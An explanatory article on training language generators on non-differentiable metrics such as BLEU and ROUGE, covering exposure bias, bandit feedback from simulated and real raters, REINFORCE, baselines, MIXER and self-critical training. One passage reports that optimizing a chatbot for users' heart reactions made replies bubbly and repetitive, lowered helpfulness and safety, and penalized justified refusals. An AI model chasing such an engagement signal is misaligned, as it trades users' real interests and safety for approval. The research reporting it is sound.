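# Training language generators on task metrics that have no gradient

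## How text generators are trained and scored, and why the score has no gradient

A text generator is a program that turns an input into text. It might translate a German sentence into English, write a headline for a news article, or caption a photograph. Developers usually judge the result with a task metric, such as BLEU for translation or ROUGE for summaries. These metrics measure how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference, a known good output usually written by a person. Neural generators learn by gradient descent, which computes how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change some number, then shifts all the parameters in the direction that improves it. Gradient descent can't find a direction that improves BLEU or ROUGE, because a small change in the parameters almost always leaves the generated text, and therefore the score, unchanged.

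Developers have therefore mostly trained generators on one quantity and reported another. According to *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015), attempts to train on the score itself go back at least to 2010, but the early ones handled only linear models or needed very many samples. The paper brought the idea to neural generators.

### Maximum-likelihood training

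A generator of this kind emits one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At every step the network takes the input x and the tokens already emitted, and computes a probability for each entry in its vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one entry. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the text so far (the prefix), and the cycle repeats until the network emits an end marker. The probability of a complete output y is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

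π(y | x; θ) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

The symbol θ stands for all the network's parameters. The distribution π is the policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here, an action is the choice of the next token. If a generator gives each of six tokens a probability of 0.9, the six-token sequence has a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

Maximum-likelihood training raises the probability of the reference, z. For each pair of input and reference in the training data it maximizes

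log π(z | x; θ) = Σₜ log π(zₜ | x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁; θ)

All the conditioning tokens on the right come from the reference, which is called teacher forcing. Each term is a smooth function of θ, so backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, applies directly. Training also takes less compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text. Other common names for this objective are cross-entropy training and next-token prediction.

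### Exposure bias

Ranzato and colleagues criticized this objective on two grounds. The first is that the network sees different prefixes in training and in use. During training, it predicts the fifth word of "the cat sat on the mat" from the four correct words before it. In use, it predicts the fifth word from the four words it has just generated, which may form a prefix that never appeared in the training data, such as "the cat is on". Ranzato and colleagues called this discrepancy exposure bias and expected errors to accumulate quickly along the output.

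Researchers still disagree about how much harm exposure bias does. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had a language model continue both genuine Wikipedia text and text the model had generated. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of genuine text should be clearly better, and the advantage should grow with the length of the prefix. They divided the BLEU score for continuations of genuine text by the score for continuations of generated text. The ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for prefixes of 20 to 60 words, with no upward trend. To check that the measure could detect damage, they also shuffled the words of genuine prefixes, and the ratio rose from 1.06 to 1.10 over the same range. They concluded that the effect exists but is small.

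Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion, that errors do accumulate, which lowers the quality of the text. They also found that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model fits a text, does not reflect the problem. This makes sense because evaluators compute perplexity on reference prefixes, where the mismatch is absent.

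*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measures the divergence between a small model and the larger model it learns to imitate, testing on 1,000 responses of more than 100 tokens. The summed divergence is greater when the small model conditions on its own text than when it conditions on the reference, and the gap widens with length. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues, but the gap would also widen if every token added the same small amount to it. The curve therefore cannot show whether the extra divergence per token is constant or compounds.

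Theorists have meanwhile shifted attention from the prefixes to the model's capacity. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two cases. If some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution of outputs exactly, maximum-likelihood training approaches that distribution at a rate that does not depend on output length. The Hellinger distance between the generator's distribution and the true one, a bounded measure of how far apart they are, then shrinks to zero as the data grow. For any score between 0 and 1, the generator's average falls short of the data's average by at most this distance. If no setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, the squared distance can exceed that of the best available setting by a factor proportional to output length.

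*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which likelihood training chooses the worse model without any exposure bias. Each output has H independent tokens, so a wrong prefix does no harm. A single parameter serves two kinds of input. The correct outputs are fair coin flips for the common kind and a row of ones for the rare kind, which makes up one input in H. Setting the parameter to 0 is exactly right for the common inputs and wrong only for the rare ones. Likelihood training sets it to 1 even with unlimited data, because each rare input contributes H badly predicted tokens to the loss, which makes up for its rarity. The outputs for the common inputs are then off by an amount that does not shrink as H grows.

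Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, find no such amplification when they measure error by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which likelihood training minimizes. The two results are compatible because even the best available model in Jiang and colleagues' example has a large Kullback-Leibler divergence, which leaves little room for amplification. The Hellinger result is more relevant for a generator judged by a bounded score such as BLEU, because Hellinger distance limits the loss in average score.

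Developers can remove the prefix mismatch without a task metric. In on-policy distillation, which *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) applies to heavily compressed models, a small model generates text and a larger one supplies a target for every token, given the prefix that the small model produced. This method requires a better model to learn from, and it does not address the other objection of Ranzato and colleagues.

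### A token-level loss and a sequence-level score

The objection that the loss works word by word while the metric rates the finished text needs some care, because the token terms sum to exactly the log-probability of the full reference. But the loss assigns no value to the other outputs. For example, suppose two generators both give "the cat sat on the mat" a probability of 0.3. One puts the remaining 0.7 on "the cat sat on a mat" and the other puts it on gibberish. Their likelihoods are equal, although nobody would rate them as equally good translators.

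BLEU does tell them apart. Researchers at IBM devised it in 2001 for machine translation, and it starts from n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

pₙ = Σ min(count in candidate, count in reference) / (number of n-grams in candidate)

The sum runs over the distinct n-grams of the candidate. Taking the minimum is known as clipping. Without it, the output "the the the the the the" would have a perfect single-word precision against "the cat sat on the mat"; with it, only two of the six words count, because the reference contains "the" twice. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

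BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the candidate's length c is at least the reference's length r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. Without this penalty, a generator could reach high precision by outputting only a few words that are likely to be in the reference. The BLEU score runs from 0 to 1, and papers usually multiply it by 100.

Three candidates for the reference "the cat sat on the mat" show how the parts interact:

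| Candidate | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on a mat | 5/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.54 |
| the cat sat on | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| a feline was sitting on the rug | 2/7 | 1/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the precisions multiply to 1/12, whose fourth root is about 0.54. Changing one article lowers the score by almost half, because two of the three four-word sequences no longer match the reference. The fragment in the second row scores higher than the complete sentence in the first, even after the penalty. The third row is a fair paraphrase, but it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, and a single zero precision makes the geometric mean zero.

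ROUGE-N, the usual metric for summaries, divides the number of matching n-grams by the number in the reference instead of the number in the candidate, so it measures recall. The first candidate has a ROUGE-2 of 3/5 and the paraphrase 1/5. Training a generator on one metric can lower its score on the other. In a headline-writing experiment by Ranzato and colleagues, switching from maximum likelihood to training on ROUGE-2 raised ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 16.22 but lowered BLEU from 8.16 to 5.80. Training on BLEU raised BLEU to 9.32.

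### Scoring single sentences

BLEU was designed for whole documents. An evaluator adds up the matches over all sentences before computing the precisions, and at least one four-word sequence will match somewhere in a document. Training on the score, however, requires a number for each output. Filipek (2025) points out in *TensorBLEU* that one score for a whole batch is a weak, averaged signal, since it does not show which outputs were good. But on single sentences the zeros of the third row become common, and if a decent paraphrase and gibberish both get a reward of 0, the reward does not distinguish between them.

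Smoothing replaces the zero counts with small positive numbers. Chen and Cherry (2014) compared seven smoothing formulas in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, and the formulas give widely different scores to a sentence like the paraphrase about the feline. Substituting 0.1 for each zero match count gives it a BLEU of 0.07. The rule in the official toolkit of the US standards agency NIST substitutes 1/2 for the first zero and 1/4 for the second, which gives 0.13. Adding 1 to both the matches and the totals for sequences of two words or more gives 0.23, and also raises the score of "the cat sat on a mat" from 0.54 to 0.64.

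All seven formulas brought the sentence scores closer to human judgment. For translation into English, the rank correlation with human preferences rose from 0.165 without smoothing to between 0.224 and 0.236. Even a correlation of 0.236 means that BLEU ranked two translations in the same order as the human judge in only about 62 of 100 pairs, against 58 without smoothing, so the reward for any one sentence remains a rough guide. Chen and Cherry also used the smoothed scores to tune older, phrase-based translation systems. With a small set of tunable weights, no two variants differed significantly in final BLEU. With a large set, the smoothed versions usually scored slightly higher than the unsmoothed one, though on one test set they scored lower. The exact formula probably matters less for training than the spread from 0.07 to 0.23 suggests.

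Computing a score for every output also used to slow training down. Filipek moved the counting onto the graphics processor and cut the time to score 256 outputs of 1,024 tokens from 764 to 19 milliseconds. That version counts the model's own tokens instead of words, so its scores can't be compared between models that split text differently.

### Where the gradient fails

Computing the score from the parameters takes three steps, and only the first is smooth. The parameters determine the probabilities, the decoding rule turns the probabilities into tokens, and the metric turns the tokens into a number.

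Suppose that after "the cat sat on" a generator gives "a" a probability of 0.41 and "the" 0.39, and that greedy decoding gets all the other words right. The output is "the cat sat on a mat", which scores 0.54. An update that moves the two probabilities to 0.405 and 0.395 is an improvement, but it leaves the output and the score unchanged, so the measured slope is zero. A slightly larger update puts "the" ahead, and the score jumps to 1. The score is therefore a step function of the parameters, with a derivative that is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps. Sampling alone does not fix this, because for any fixed draw of the random numbers, the tokens still stay the same until some probability crosses a threshold.

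*Differentiable lower bound for expected BLEU score* (Zhukov, Golikov and Kretov, 2017) shows that the counting in BLEU can be replaced with matrix arithmetic. The paper represents a text as a matrix with one row per word, each row holding a 1 in the column for that word and zeros elsewhere. Sums of products of these rows give the counts, so BLEU becomes a formula to which the ordinary rules of differentiation apply. The gradient is still of no direct use, because each row must represent exactly one word and so cannot change smoothly from, say, "a" to "the".

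One solution is to replace the score with a smooth substitute. Maximum likelihood is such a substitute, and Zhukov and colleagues built a closer one by filling the rows with the generator's probabilities and deriving a lower bound on the average BLEU. Their derivation assumes that no word occurs twice in the reference, which is false even for "the cat sat on the mat". On a small German-English dataset, training on the bound raised BLEU under greedy decoding from 26.60 to 27.83. On a dataset over twenty times larger, it raised greedy BLEU from 17.12 to 18.65, but there was no gain (19.23 before, 19.03 after) with beam search, which tracks several partial outputs at once (five here).

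### The expected reward

Policy gradients, minimum risk training and actor-critic methods take another way out. They leave the score as it is and maximize its average over the outputs that the generator might produce:

J(θ) = E[R(y, z)] = Σ π(y | x; θ) × R(y, z)

The output y is a sample from the policy, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. R is the reward, the number that the metric assigns to y given the reference z. Training also averages J over the inputs in the data. The parameters appear only in π, which is smooth, and R is a constant for any given output. The gradient of J is therefore the sum of the gradients of the probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed reward, and computing it doesn't require differentiating R.

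In the running example, suppose the fifth word is "the" with probability p and "a" otherwise, and the other five words are certain. Then the expected BLEU is J = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.54 = 0.54 + 0.46p. Raising p from 0.40 to 0.41 raises J by about 0.005 but does not change the score of the greedy output. J also differs between the two generators with equal likelihoods. It is about 0.68 (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.54) for the one whose wrong outputs are close to the reference, and about 0.3 for the one whose wrong outputs are gibberish.

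Because the outputs are sampled from the policy, each prefix is the generator's own, so an objective of this form addresses exposure bias as well as the mismatch between loss and score. With one reference per input, a generator that always reproduces the reference maximizes both this objective and likelihood. The two objectives rank imperfect generators differently, and they also have different optima when the data contain several good outputs for the same input. Maximizing likelihood then spreads probability over all of them, while J, which is linear in the probabilities, is highest when all the probability is on the output that scores best on average.

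The sum has too many terms to compute exactly. Ranzato and colleagues worked with vocabularies of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words. Ten-word sentences alone allow about 10⁴⁰ possible outputs, so training has to estimate the gradient from a few samples.

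## When a reference is available during training and when it is not

Estimating the gradient from samples means scoring text that the current model has just generated, which is online training. BLEU can score these new outputs without new references, because each reference belongs to an input rather than to a particular output. If the training data pair a German sentence with the reference "the cat sat on the mat", BLEU can use that reference to score every translation the model samples for the sentence.

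Whether BLEU is available therefore depends on where the inputs come from. In the experiments of Ranzato and colleagues, the model generated its outputs during training, but the inputs came from labelled datasets, so BLEU and ROUGE worked as rewards. A developer who trains on unlabelled text, such as German news articles that nobody has translated, has no references to compare the outputs with. A deployed system also lacks references when users type in their own sentences. Users may rate the translation, but they rarely know the correct one.

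Writing the missing references on demand is slow and expensive. It takes professional expertise, as Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) point out in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, and even the smaller of their two datasets has 40,000 sentences. Someone listening to a live translation of a speech has time for a quick judgment at most. The generator's own best guess cannot replace the reference, because scoring against it would reward the model for repeating itself.

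Even when a reference exists, scoring against it underrates many good outputs, such as the paraphrase about the feline. *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2016) allows several outputs for the same input to have zero loss. A rating gives the model less information than a reference, because it doesn't show the right words, but it isn't tied to one wording.

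### Learning from one number per output

A user's rating of a single translation is an example of bandit feedback. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler finds out what the chosen machine pays and nothing about the others. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. An input x arrives.
2. The model samples one output y and shows it.
3. A number R(y) comes back.
4. An update raises log π(y | x; θ) in proportion to R(y).

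With bandit feedback, the model receives a score for one output per input, but no reference and no scores for other outputs. With a labelled dataset, a developer can sample and score many outputs for the same input. Because bandit feedback allows only one attempt per input, and an untrained model would almost never sample a good translation, developers first train translation models by maximum likelihood on whatever references exist, then improve them with bandit feedback.

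Most of the early experiments simulated human ratings instead of collecting them from users. The researchers took a labelled dataset, computed each sampled translation's BLEU score against its reference, and gave the learner only that score.

Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) tried this first with an older, phrase-based system, in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*. They had tuned the system on European Parliament proceedings and wanted it to translate news commentary from French to English. The system learned from bandit feedback to re-rank its lists of 5,000 candidate translations, and BLEU rose from 25.79 to 27.05. Tuning on news references reached 28.54, so the single-number feedback achieved a little under half of that gain. Training took 100 passes through 43,194 sentences, which would require more than four million ratings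 if people supplied the feedback.

Learning from comparisons seemed to require less feedback than learning from numeric scores. In the later experiments of Sokolov and colleagues, the simulated user only indicated which of two sampled translations was better. The system reached its best state after 115,000 rounds, compared with 370,000 for numeric scores, and had a slightly higher final BLEU score (27.3 vs. 26.7). The gradient estimates were also less noisy.

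That advantage disappeared when Kreutzer and colleagues moved to neural models. Comparisons raised BLEU by at most 1.79 points on news commentary and by less than 0.3 on TED talks. Numeric scores, with the average past reward subtracted as a baseline, raised it by 4.08 on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks. The news commentary score rose from 27.20 to 31.28, about two thirds of the way to the 33.31 that further training on references achieved. On parliamentary text, which the model had already learned to translate, training on references lowered BLEU by more than 4 points and bandit training lowered it by about 2.

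Each of the best runs used roughly 750,000 scores. A reference can be used to score any number of outputs for its input, but a rating applies to one output and is of little use once the model produces different ones. The simulations are therefore a poor guide to how much it would cost to learn from human ratings.

### Simulating the faults of human raters

A hidden reference is also an unusually good rater. It is consistent, it distinguishes fine gradations, and it rewards exactly the quantity on which the experimenter later evaluates the model. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, degraded it in three ways. They rounded the scores to a coarse scale, added random noise, and skewed the scores to imitate harsh or lenient raters by raising them to a power. The rounding and the skew would have the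 following effect on two translations of "the cat sat on the mat", starting from the smoothed BLEU that the paper uses:

| Simulated rater | the cat sat on a mat | a feline was sitting on the rug |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Six-point scale | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Good or bad | 1 | 0 |
| Harsh (fourth power) | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Lenient (fourth root) | 0.89 | 0.69 |

The noise was based on real ratings of 7,200 translations, each scored from 0 to 100 by several crowd workers. The workers agreed fairly well on very good and very bad translations, but when the average rating was 50, an individual rating could easily fall anywhere between 20 and 80.

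With exact scores, one pass over about 165,000 sentences raised the average sentence score by 2.82 points for German to English and by 1.08 for Chinese to English. The gains on unseen test sentences are more informative, because over 95% of the 165,000 had already appeared in the supervised training data. Test BLEU rose by 1.82 points for German and 0.86 for Chinese. One more pass of ordinary training on the references would have raised it by 1.48 and 1.18, so training on scores alone worked better for German.

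Most of the faults did little harm. Using a scale with six or more levels did not reduce the gain, and even ratings of only good or bad gave a gain of at least a point. Under most degrees of skew, at least 90% of the gain remained, although the harshest rater reduced it by 35% for Chinese. Noise did the most harm, removing about 30% of the gain at the level of the real crowd workers. This is probably because a harsh or lenient rater still rates the better translation higher, whereas a noisy one sometimes reverses the order. With the fitted noise, the feline sentence would get a higher rating than "the cat sat on a mat" about 7% of the time, and the order of two translations of similar quality would be reversed far more often.

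### Ratings from real users

Another drawback of learning from live users is that they see the outputs the model tries out. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2017 competition run by Amazon and Heidelberg University, in which each system submitted translations to an online service and got back one quality estimate per translation. *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task* (2017) reports that the University of Maryland's entry at first got worse through exploration and then gradually improved.

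A company can avoid showing such experiments by training on logs of what an existing system produced and how users responded. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, did this at eBay, whose customers could give one to five stars to Spanish translations of product titles. The log held 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. When three bilingual experts re-rated 1,000 of the titles, their average ratings did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05). For example, customers gave one star to the title for a packet of bean seeds in three colours, and the experts gave it 4.66. A customer's rating may reflect the photograph, the product or the purchase as much as the translation. The experts did not agree well with each other either, so the titles were hard to judge.

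Training on the star ratings did not improve the model. BLEU went from 28.38 to 28.19, and shuffling the ratings at random among the translations also gave 28.19. Ignoring the ratings and treating the logged translations as references raised BLEU to 34.47. Keeping only the five-star translations gave 34.35, and a random selection of the same size gave 34.16, differences too small to be significant. The new model had not been trained on product titles before, and it benefited from the older system's translations whether or not customers had liked them.

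Customers' searches were a better source of rewards. If someone searches for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicks on a translated title, the title should probably say "candado" and not "cerradura", another Spanish word for a lock. Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded each word of a translation that matched the query. The overlap between titles and queries was 68%, compared with 63% for a model trained on the same logs without word-level rewards, while BLEU hardly differed (34.52 against 34.39).

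### How reliably people rate translations

The eBay star ratings came from customers who had no instructions. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much better the ratings get under controlled conditions. They recruited university students fluent in German and English. Without seeing a reference, sixteen students rated 800 translations of TED talks on a five-point scale, and fourteen were shown the same translations in pairs and chose between the two in each pair.

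The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Comparisons, which people often assume to be easier, were hardly more reliable between raters than the five-point scale:

| Ratings | Five-point scale | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After adjusting for each rater's average and spread | 0.28 | not applicable |
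| After also removing inconsistent raters | 0.51 (8 raters left) | 0.39 (5 raters left) |

The adjustment helps because one student may give a 3 where another gives a 4. Comparisons have no equivalent correction, and a tie doesn't show whether both items are good or both are bad. The students found it hard to weigh different types of error against each other and to rate long sentences with a few serious mistakes. Each student also rated some items twice, and their two ratings agreed only moderately, at 0.40 on the scale and 0.51 for pairs, a difference that was not statistically significant. Much of the noise therefore comes from the individual rater, and ratings from more people can average it out but not prevent it.

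### Rating a translation while it is being written

A single score for a whole sentence does not show which words were wrong. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation* (Lam, Kreutzer and Riezler, 2018) describes a system that also requests ratings of partial translations. As it generates a sentence, the system tracks the average entropy of its word predictions, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the vocabulary. When the entropy rises far enough above its running average, the system pauses and requests a rating of the text so far. It requests another when the sentence is complete. The system updates immediately after each rating, and if a partial translation scores at least 0.8, it keeps that text and continues from there.

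On French news commentary, the interactive system raised BLEU by 2.18 points in one pass over about 10,000 sentences, compared with 0.55 points when only whole sentences were rated. However, the interactive system used about five ratings per sentence instead of one, so the two did not require equal effort. Setting the entropy threshold a margin above the running average reduced the number of ratings. Without that margin, the system used about 16 ratings per sentence, and BLEU on the validation data was only 0.47 points higher.

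The raters were again simulated. The score was the overlap in short character sequences between the partial translation and the reference cut to the same length. Scoring partial translations this way makes the problem of having a single reference worse. In one of the paper's examples, the reference begins "at a jerusalem day rally", and the system gets a rating of 0 for starting with "in". A human rater could not yet know whether "in" was wrong, because a good translation might begin with "in December 2001". It is unclear how people would rate such fragments, or whether they would tolerate five interruptions per sentence.

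### Learning from user reactions in 2025

Recent work with real users has moved from translation to chatbots. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that users can add to replies from Meta's assistant. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million logged replies to predict the probability of a heart, then trained a language model to raise this prediction along with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a moderate weight on hearts increased their frequency by 9.7% and a higher weight by 28%.

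Unlike the stars at eBay, this signal was predictable enough to train on. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the predicted and actual changes in hearts had a correlation of 0.95. But the live test measured the same reaction that training had raised, so it can't show that the answers were better. The helpfulness score fell as the weight on hearts increased, and safety declined too. The tone became more bubbly, and too much optimization led to repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals, which users seldom give a heart.

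Feedback can also be written rather than numerical, or arrive late. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), a model learns to generate responses that would receive a given written comment. It then generates responses for positive comments, receives new comments on them, and trains on the responses and new comments. *Bandit and Delayed Feedback in Online Structured Prediction* (2025) considers delayed feedback. If the correct output appears only after D rounds, the method's total excess loss over T rounds grows no faster than D^(2/3) × T^(1/3), so the average excess per round shrinks as T grows. The paper's experiments with bandit feedback are on classification, which has far fewer possible outputs than text generation.

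### Options without a reference

Unlabelled text and live users don't provide references, so a developer can collect human ratings, have another model write the references, or train a predictor of the score. Machine-written references allow the developer to compute BLEU again, and results on eBay's logged translations show that they can be more useful than unreliable ratings. Human ratings provide information that no existing system has, but online training uses them up quickly.

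A small number of ratings can support more training if they are used to train a predictor, which can then score as many new samples as needed. Kreutzer and colleagues tested this with their students' five-point ratings of 800 translations. Training directly on the rated translations raised BLEU from 27.0 to 27.5, and training against a predictor of the ratings raised it to 28.1. A predictor trained on BLEU scores for the same translations reached 28.2, so noise in the human ratings made almost no difference here. The shortage of ratings mattered much more, since training with unlimited scores from hidden references reached 32.5. Both predictors had also trained on 90,000 translations from other domains with scores computed from references, which may account for some of the improvement.

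## Estimating the gradient from sampled outputs

For a single input, the expected reward is J = Σ π(y) × R(y), where π(y) is short for π(y | x; θ). The standard way to estimate the gradient of J from samples is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Most later methods for training language models on rewards modify REINFORCE.

### REINFORCE

Let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the parameters θ. Since the rewards are constants,

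∇J = Σ R(y) × ∇π(y)

Sampling can't estimate this sum directly. Samples from the policy estimate averages in which each output counts in proportion to its probability, and these terms have no factor π(y). The rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), supplies the missing factor. Rearranging it gives ∇π(y) = π(y) × ∇log π(y), and substituting this into the sum gives

∇J = Σ π(y) × R(y) × ∇log π(y) = E[R(y) × ∇log π(y)]

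The right-hand side is an average over the policy's outputs, so even one sample gives an estimate that is correct on average. Each training step samples an output, runs the metric on it, and multiplies the gradient of the output's log-probability by the score. The step doesn't need the metric's gradient, so the metric can be BLEU, a star rating or any program that returns a number.

Backpropagation computes ∇log π(y) as in maximum-likelihood training. At each step, the network produces a number called a logit for every vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Increasing the log-probability of a sampled token raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that other token's probability. Ranzato and colleagues point out that this is almost the maximum-likelihood update, except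 that the sampled token replaces the reference token and the reward scales the step.

All tokens in an output share the same reward. Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model samples "the cat sat on a mat", which has a BLEU score of 0.54. The update reinforces the incorrect "a" along with the five correct words. The model learns to prefer "the" only because other samples contain it and score higher, which is one reason the method needs many samples.

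### Subtracting a baseline

An example with two possible outputs shows how noisy the estimates are. The first output has probability 0.7 and reward 0.2, and the second has probability 0.3 and reward 0.8, so the expected reward is J = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. Each output has its own logit. If sampling draws the second output, the estimated gradient for the second output's logit is 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56. If it draws the first, the estimate for that same logit is 0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.06. The average, 0.3 × 0.56 − 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.126, is the exact gradient. But 70% of the draws push the better output's logit down, because any positive reward reinforces whichever output is drawn.

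Subtracting a baseline b from the reward reduces this noise. It adds the term −b × ∇log π(y) to each estimate, and the average of that term is zero:

Σ π(y) × b × ∇log π(y) = b × Σ ∇π(y) = b × ∇(Σ π(y)) = b × ∇1 = 0

The last step works because the probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the parameters. The baseline can be any number, provided that it doesn't depend on the output it is subtracted from. Using the average reward of 0.38 as the baseline changes the example as follows:

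| Baseline | Estimate from the first output (70% of draws) | Estimate from the second output (30%) | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | 0.56 | 0.126 | 0.081 |
| 0.38 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.126 | 0.012 |

The variance falls by a factor of almost seven, so training needs about a seventh as many samples for the same precision. Either draw now also raises the probability of the better output, because drawing the poor one gives a negative weight (0.2 − 0.38 = −0.18), which lowers the poor one's probability.

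The average reward is a convenient baseline but not always the best one. In this example, a baseline of 0.62 would make both estimates exactly 0.126 and remove the variance. Finding such a value requires knowing the gradients in advance, though, so most methods estimate the average reward instead, differing mainly in how they do so. Ranzato and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict the final score from the generator's internal state at each step. They did not use the regression's errors to update the generator, to prevent feedback between the two.

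### Why a random policy does not improve

A baseline doesn't help when every sample gets the same reward. An untrained generator picks each word almost at random from a vocabulary of about 10,000. If it writes six words, the chance that any of them occurs in "the cat sat on the mat" is about 0.3%. The chance of a matching four-word sequence, which is required for a nonzero unsmoothed BLEU score, is roughly one in 10¹⁵. If all rewards are zero, the estimated gradient is also zero. Ranzato and colleagues never got plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time when starting from an untrained generator.

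Maximum-likelihood training solves this by narrowing the choice of words before the model receives any rewards. On one dataset, a trained language model had a perplexity of 50, which means it was about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words.

Hashimoto and Tsuruoka (2018), in *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Sentence Generation by Vocabulary Prediction*, narrowed the choice of words further. For each input, a separate network predicted up to 1,000 words likely to occur in the output, and the generator could use only those. On English-Japanese translation, REINFORCE still gave very low BLEU scores when it followed only a few passes of maximum-likelihood training, but the smaller vocabulary helped. They also warn against too much pretraining, because a model that has fitted its training references perfectly will sample the same output every time,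 leaving REINFORCE with nothing to compare it with.

### MIXER: extending the reward backwards

Pretraining was not enough for Ranzato and colleagues, who also introduced the reward gradually. Their method, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), has three steps:

1. Train by maximum likelihood for 20 or 25 passes through the data.
2. For the next five passes, use maximum likelihood on all but the last two or three tokens of each sequence. The model samples those last tokens itself, and REINFORCE trains them on the score of the completed output.
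3. Move the boundary two or three tokens earlier and repeat, until REINFORCE covers the whole sequence.

For the sentence about the cat, with steps of two tokens, the model first receives "the cat sat on" from the reference and samples two more words. Almost any sensible ending gets a substantial score, and the scores differ enough to show which ending is better. In the next stage the model continues from "the cat", and in the last stage it writes the whole sentence.

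The paper compares MIXER with another method that exposes a model to its own words, Data as Demonstrator. That method sometimes replaces a reference word in the prefix with the model's prediction, but the training target is still the next reference word. The targets can therefore be wrong. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is "walk" again. The test scores with greedy decoding were:

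| Training | Translation (BLEU) | Headlines (ROUGE-2) | Captions (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 17.74 | 13.01 | 27.80 |
| Data as Demonstrator | 20.12 | 12.18 | 28.16 |
| MIXER | 20.73 | 16.22 | 29.16 |

MIXER had the best score on all three tasks. On translation, Data as Demonstrator achieved about four fifths of MIXER's gain without using BLEU as a reward, so most of the improvement there may have come from training on imperfect prefixes. The headline results are better evidence that the reward helped, since Data as Demonstrator lowered ROUGE-2 and MIXER raised it by more than three points.

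Training the headline model on ROUGE-2 lowered its BLEU score, but training it on BLEU also raised its ROUGE-2 score, to 15.1. Training on ROUGE-2 itself raised that score further, to 16.22.

### Self-critical training

A learned baseline has to keep up with a generator that changes throughout training. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, replaced it with the score of the model's own greedy output. For each image, the model samples one caption and produces another by greedy decoding. The metric scores both, and the difference multiplies the gradient of the sampled caption:

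(R(sampled caption) − R(greedy caption)) × ∇log π(sampled caption)

Training makes a sample more probable if it scores higher than the greedy caption and less probable if it scores lower. Using the greedy caption's score as the baseline requires one more round of decoding but no extra network. It also ties training to how the model will be used, because each sample is compared with what the model would currently output.

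The greedy baseline does not always give the lowest variance. In the example with two outputs, the greedy output is the first one, so the baseline is 0.2 and the variance is 0.037. This is lower than without a baseline but three times as high as with the average reward as the baseline. The 70% of draws that match the greedy output contribute nothing to the gradient estimate. Rennie and colleagues found that the gradients were noisier than with a learned baseline in the first pass of training, when most samples scored far below the greedy caption, but generally less noisy after that.

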